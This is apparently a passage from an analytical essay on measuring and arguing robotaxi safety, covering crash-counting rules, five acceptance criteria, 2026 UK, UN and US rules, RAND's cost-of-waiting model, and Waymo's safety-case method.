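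Pooling data cannot measure safety in new places. In the summer of 2026, Waymo opened its service to everyone in Dallas and Houston and was preparing to start driverless operation in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. None of these cities is in the comparison. Denver also gets regular snow, which is rare in the five metropolitan areas in the data. The benchmark also excludes freeways, so the record does not address the concerns that led California to bar Waymo from them.

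Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its car while the car was in traffic. If a driver swerves to avoid a badly placed Waymo and hits a tree, the crash does not count. Waymo sensibly explains that police data omit untouched vehicles too. But the rule would hide dangerous behavior that might be more common in robotaxis than in human drivers, such as stopping where nobody expects it.

Other harms involve no collision. A Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026). Such delays and the school bus violations rarely appear in the federal crash data.

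A count of crashes can miss what a car does after the impact. In 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit and then dragged the person, probably making the injuries worse. That crash would be one entry in a table of serious injuries whether the car had stopped or driven on. But it revealed a fault that every car with the same software might have shared, and it helped to end Cruise's driverless programme. To find such faults, investigators have to examine individual crashes, including those that barely change the crash rate.

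## How safe is safe enough, and how the case is argued

Somebody has to decide how much harm to accept before a crash record can show that a fleet is safe enough. Engineers call the rule for this decision an acceptance criterion. Regulators and developers use five main criteria, and a fleet can meet one and fail another.

### Five acceptance criteria

A fixed numerical limit might allow one death in 200 million miles. Anyone can compare a fleet's rate with it, and it stays the same if human drivers get worse. Choosing the limit is harder, and no practical amount of driving can confirm that a fleet meets a very strict one. The UK government considered a numerical target for its new rules and decided against it. Its consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), explains that the first fleets will drive too little to give statistically significant results, that some police forces' collision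 data are unreliable, and that collision figures arrive only after a minister has authorised the vehicle.

A second approach is to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) names as Britain's main criterion. A developer has to keep adding protection until the next measure would cost far more than it is worth. According to *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020), criteria for tolerable risk often include a level of risk that is acceptable only if the developer has done this. The requirement gets stricter as technology improves, since a sensor that was too expensive five years ago may be cheap now.

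Robotaxi companies usually compare their cars with human drivers. Engineers call a favourable result a positive risk balance, and in 2017 a German government ethics commission made this a condition for licensing automated cars. The result depends heavily on which drivers, vehicles and roads are included in the comparison. Koopman and Widen point out that the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times that on its safest. They also imagine automated cars with 10 per cent fewer deaths than ordinary traffic, entirely because they all have automatic emergency braking and many older cars do not. A person would drive one of these cars more safely than its computer does. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy.

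ISO 26262 defines safety as "absence of unreasonable risk" and calls a risk unreasonable if it is unacceptable "in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". This definition can cover anything a society objects to, but nobody can calculate it. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) found that an earlier UN regulation and the EU's rules both use this definition, with human driving as the baseline. Neither makes clear which harms count beyond injuries in accidents.

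Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead compares a self-driving vehicle with a "careful and competent" human driver, which the UK Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* calls the legal benchmark for judging people's driving. This standard is stricter than a comparison with the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Suppose such people do 10 per cent of the driving and account for 40 per cent of deaths. Everyone else then accounts for 60 per cent of the deaths in 90 per cent of the miles, a rate one-third below the average. A fleet 20 per cent safer than average would therefore fall short of the careful and competent standard.

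### The rules in 2026

Under the British Act, the transport secretary must consult a statement of safety principles before authorising a self-driving vehicle, and must assess the whole fleet against it every year. The government published a draft in June 2026 and took comments until 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The Act allows a standard higher than that of careful and competent drivers, and some respondents to an earlier call for evidence wanted one. The draft keeps to that minimum. Officials argue that nobody has defined a higher standard and that demanding one would delay the benefits.

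The draft's ten principles mostly describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and responding to emergency services. The UK government predicts that if each vehicle behaves like a careful driver, the fleet will be as safe as careful drivers. But a car could show all these behaviours in a test and still fail in traffic conditions the test didn't cover, so the annual assessment matters at least as much as the authorisation.

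A UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The database GlobalAutoRegs lists it as number 185. It combines two of the criteria by requiring systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver and to pose no unreasonable risk, according to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*. Manufacturers must support this with a safety case and a company-wide safety management system. The British government expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027.

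In the United States, manufacturers need no federal approval before they put a vehicle on the road. The SELF DRIVE Act, which a House panel advanced on 10 February 2026, would set safety standards and override state laws on autonomous vehicles, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). Developers would have to write a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. By June, the House Energy and Commerce Committee had passed a broader Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, and a separate bill covered driverless commercial vehicles that cross state lines, according to Holland & Knight (2026), but none of the three had become law.

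### One fleet, five verdicts

Suppose human drivers would cause 100 deaths in 10 billion miles, 10 of them among cyclists. A robotaxi fleet drives the same distance on the same streets with 50 deaths, 20 of them among cyclists. The fleet has halved total deaths but doubled deaths among cyclists.

| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles | Pass | The fleet's rate is 0.5 |
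| As low as reasonably practicable | Depends on the remedies | The developer must adopt any affordable measure that would protect cyclists |
| Fewer deaths than human drivers | Pass | 50 is less than 100 |
| No unreasonable risk | Open | Society has to judge whether the shift in risk is acceptable |
| Careful and competent driver | Probable fail | The British draft rules out a "disproportionate increase in risk to any group" |

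Setting a separate numerical limit for cyclists changes the result. If that limit is the human rate of 0.1 cyclist deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet fails, because its own rate is 0.2.

To apply the "reasonably practicable" criterion, suppose an extra side sensor costs $1,000 per car and would prevent 10 of the 20 cyclist deaths. If each car lasts 200,000 miles, the fleet needs 50,000 cars to drive 10 billion miles. The sensors then cost $50 million, or $5 million for each death prevented. A regulator who considers $10 million a reasonable price for preventing a death would require them. If no affordable measure existed, the fleet could meet the criterion with cyclist deaths still doubled.

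In assessing unreasonable risk, the US regulator NHTSA looks for a specific behaviour or design fault behind a pattern of harm. Koopman and Widen observe that it has not historically weighed a vehicle's net effect on safety. It could therefore order a recall over harm to the cyclists even if total deaths had fallen.

But nobody can apply these verdicts without first noticing the problem. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would take 48 years to cover 10 billion miles. Each year it would have about 0.4 cyclist deaths instead of 0.2, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Regulators who want to protect cyclists therefore need a limit on injuries, which are common enough to count.

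### What a better average does not excuse

Koopman and Widen agree that automated cars should cause less harm than human drivers, but consider this only one of several conditions. Another is that a fleet should not shift risk onto a vulnerable group. In the invented fleet, most of the benefit goes to people other than cyclists, and the cyclists who die may never have chosen to use a robotaxi. A European Commission ethics report likewise recommends that no category of road user face more harm, even if total harm falls.

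Another condition is that the system does not drive negligently. If a person runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, a court judges that act regardless of how many years the person had driven safely. Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They would hold the manufacturer responsible when a computer driver is negligent in the same way.

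They would not let a company dismiss every crash that was legally someone else's fault, either. A robotaxi that often brakes for no visible reason might be rear-ended twice as often as a human driver without ever being legally at fault. They therefore want both at-fault crashes and total crashes below the human level.

Koopman and Widen object to repeated law-breaking even when it seems harmless. Tesla had to recall software that rolled through stop signs at low speed. They say that a company that finds a traffic law too strict should lobby to change it. After Waymo's school bus violations, Koopman suggested that states consider something like the penalty points that human drivers receive. Enough points would force a fleet to stop operating, or at least to avoid the conditions in which it keeps breaking the law.

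A reader replied to Koopman that nearly everyone breaks several traffic laws a day, and that some rare failures might be acceptable in a fleet with far fewer deaths. Penalty points would also be unfair if regulators based them on total violations, because a large fleet drives as much as thousands of people. Using the rate of violations per encounter would solve that problem.

The reader's argument is stronger for unknown faults than for known ones. No developer can find every weakness before release. But once a company knows that its cars pass stopped school buses, it chooses to accept that risk each day it keeps them on the road at school times. It doesn't have to accept the risk for the sake of average safety, since it could keep the cars away from the buses and still offer most of the benefit.

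### The cost of waiting

Strict conditions can also lead to deaths in ordinary crashes while regulators wait for better cars. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled this danger in a 2017 study, summarised in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). In one scenario, cars that are 10 per cent safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020 and become about 90 per cent safer by 2035. In another, regulators hold cars back until they are nearly perfect, in 2040. Early release saves 1.1 million lives by 2070, compared with 580,000 for late release.

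Kalra and Groves examined 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how fast people adopt autonomous cars and how fast the cars improve. Releasing them early saved more lives in the long run in every scenario, and in the short run in most.

The model assumes that the cars are better than human drivers on the day they go on sale, but nobody could have confirmed a 10 per cent advantage by then. Kalra's earlier study with Paddock estimated that testing for a 20 per cent advantage would take 11 billion miles, and halving the advantage roughly quadruples the distance. The model also counts lives without regard to whose they are, so it does not address the objection about cyclists.

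Kalra herself thinks the right threshold for release is probably somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and near-perfection, because a backlash after a crash could halt the industry. RAND discloses that her spouse co-founded a company that develops autonomous vehicles, and says that neither he nor his employers influenced the study.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Koopman and Widen do not demand near-perfection. They conflict mainly when a developer has to stop or restrict a fleet that is safer on average than human drivers. The invented fleet saves 5 lives per billion miles. If it drives 4 million miles a week and stops for three months to fix its problem with cyclists, human drivers take over about 52 million miles, and expected deaths rise by roughly 0.25. If it carried a tenth of all US traffic, the same pause would lead to about 375 more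 deaths.

A pause therefore causes the least disruption while a fleet is small, which is also when its developer has the least evidence about its safety. For a very large fleet, a narrower restriction, such as lower speeds near cyclists, would make more sense than stopping every car.

### Claim, argument and evidence

After choosing a criterion, a developer has to persuade other people that the cars meet it. A safety case does this by combining a claim, evidence (test results, analyses and driving records), and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. For example, a million simulated miles support a claim about real streets only if the developer can argue that the simulator represents those streets well enough.

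UL 4600 sets a minimum list of topics for a safety case but leaves the format to the developer. Its long lists of prompts about unusual conditions help authors avoid overlooking something. It also highly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards, as Koopman and Widen note. Checking each hazard separately could let through a hundred small risks that are intolerable together. After release, developers must track safety performance indicators, which measure whether the safety case still holds, and use the results to correct the system.

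Waymo described how it builds its own case in a paper by Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*. For each testing method, the company states a criterion and then defends two claims: that the criterion is reasonable, and that the method provides credible evidence that the cars meet it. Here is one branch of such a case, with an invented result at the end:

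1. The robotaxi service poses no unreasonable risk in this city with this software release.
2. Hazards can come from the car's hardware and computing, from its driving, or from the way the company runs the service. The driving poses no unreasonable risk.
3. Safe driving includes avoiding collisions when another road user creates the danger. The car does this well enough.
4. In each group of test scenarios, the car performs at least as well as a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and watching the danger.
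5. In 400 simulated scenarios in which a cyclist swerves into the car's path, the model driver hits 31 cyclists and the car hits 12.

Waymo's template also has columns for limitations and counter-arguments. In this branch, one limitation would be that the tests cover only dangers started by others, and another would be that they give weaker evidence about the most severe crashes. The counter-arguments column might give the reasons for rejecting the average driver as a benchmark.

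The result in step 5 supports step 4 for one group of scenarios, and the claim about the city needs many other branches. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria that Waymo uses before a release. They include predicted collision rates, compliance with road rules, cybersecurity, and stops that obstruct traffic. Another covers behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists. The invented fleet would do well on its total collision rate but would probably do poorly on this criterion.

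Outsiders can't tell whether it would actually fail, because Waymo's paper gives no targets. Waymo has no formula for combining the twelve results, and the paper says that nobody can yet add up all the risks of such a system numerically. Instead, specialists report on each method, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The board can also limit how many miles the fleet drives, divide those miles among cities, and release the software in phases.

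This flexibility helps when the evidence is uneven, because a board can restrict a release to the places where its evidence is strongest instead of approving or rejecting it outright. But a board under commercial pressure could also explain away a bad result, so its reasons need to be on record for someone else to check.

### Doubts about safety cases

Nancy Leveson has warned that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. A tidy diagram of claims can also make a weak argument look strong. Favarò and colleagues accept that the criticism may apply to Waymo's format. Their main remedies are the columns for limitations and counter-arguments, a team of authors who did not develop the testing methods, and an additional reviewer from inside the company.

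These measures help, but the counter-argument column lists alternatives with Waymo's reasons for rejecting them, so the company answers every objection itself. An outside reviewer could leave an objection open. The German testing company TÜV SÜD has audited Waymo's methods and processes, including its remote assistance, according to Waymo's *Independent Audits* (2025). Such an audit can establish that a company follows sound procedures, but it is much weaker evidence that the cars are safe enough, because that depends on the targets and the results.

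There is also no agreed way to express how confident a reader should be in a whole safety case. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus even on how to build one. Suppose a case rests on 20 claims, and an assessor is 99 per cent sure of each. If the claims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is about 82 per cent. If they are not independent, it could be anywhere from 80 to 99 per cent. The 99 per cent figures may be little more than expert guesses.

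Recording each doubt separately shows which claims depend on the same assumption, although it does not produce a single number. If 15 of 20 claims rely on one simulator, a reviewer should examine the simulator first.

Secrecy makes safety claims harder to check. Waymo's 2023 paper describes its method but does not include the safety case itself. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, told a congressional hearing that the draft SELF DRIVE Act would not require companies to routinely submit safety cases, Smart Cities Dive reported. In written testimony, Brooks (2026) also objected that the draft would let manufacturers hide crash details.

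Companies have some good reasons to keep a full safety case secret, since it could help competitors or attackers. An independent assessor or a regulator can read it in confidence. Companies could still publish the main claims, targets and results without any code, which would be enough for the public to judge whether a company had met its own standard.

The best answer to all three objections is to make claims that driving data can refute. If a developer claims in its safety case that its cars illegally pass at most one in 100,000 stopped school buses, and they illegally pass two of the first 2,000 they encounter, the developer has to withdraw that claim and every higher claim that depends on it until there is new evidence.

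Waymo says its readiness reviews use all twelve of its criteria, which include compliance with road rules. Its August 2025 update presumably passed such a review, but only driving data revealed the update's school bus fault.

### Five tests for a closed gap

A developer can reasonably say that the gap between designed and actual behaviour has closed, and that the system is safe enough, if the system passes all five of these tests. Too little evidence counts as a failure, because otherwise a developer could pass by not collecting any.

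| Test | Observation that would fail it |
|---|---|
| The developer states the harm, system boundary, operating conditions, period and versions, tolerated risk and confidence before the results come in | Two competent assessors cannot agree whether a particular crash counts against the claim |
| An assessor can trace the claim to evidence from data collection, training, deployment and adaptation | Cars carry passengers with a software version whose training data or test results nobody can identify |
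| A measured bound limits how far the real system departs from its design | New road tests exceed the bound more often than the developer said they would |
| Harm is below the acceptance criterion, both in total and for each group that the claim protects | The upper confidence limit for injuries to cyclists is above the tolerated rate |
| Each fix passes a test that the faulty version would probably have failed | The fault recurs above its target rate after every car has the update, or the cars have met the situation too rarely to tell |
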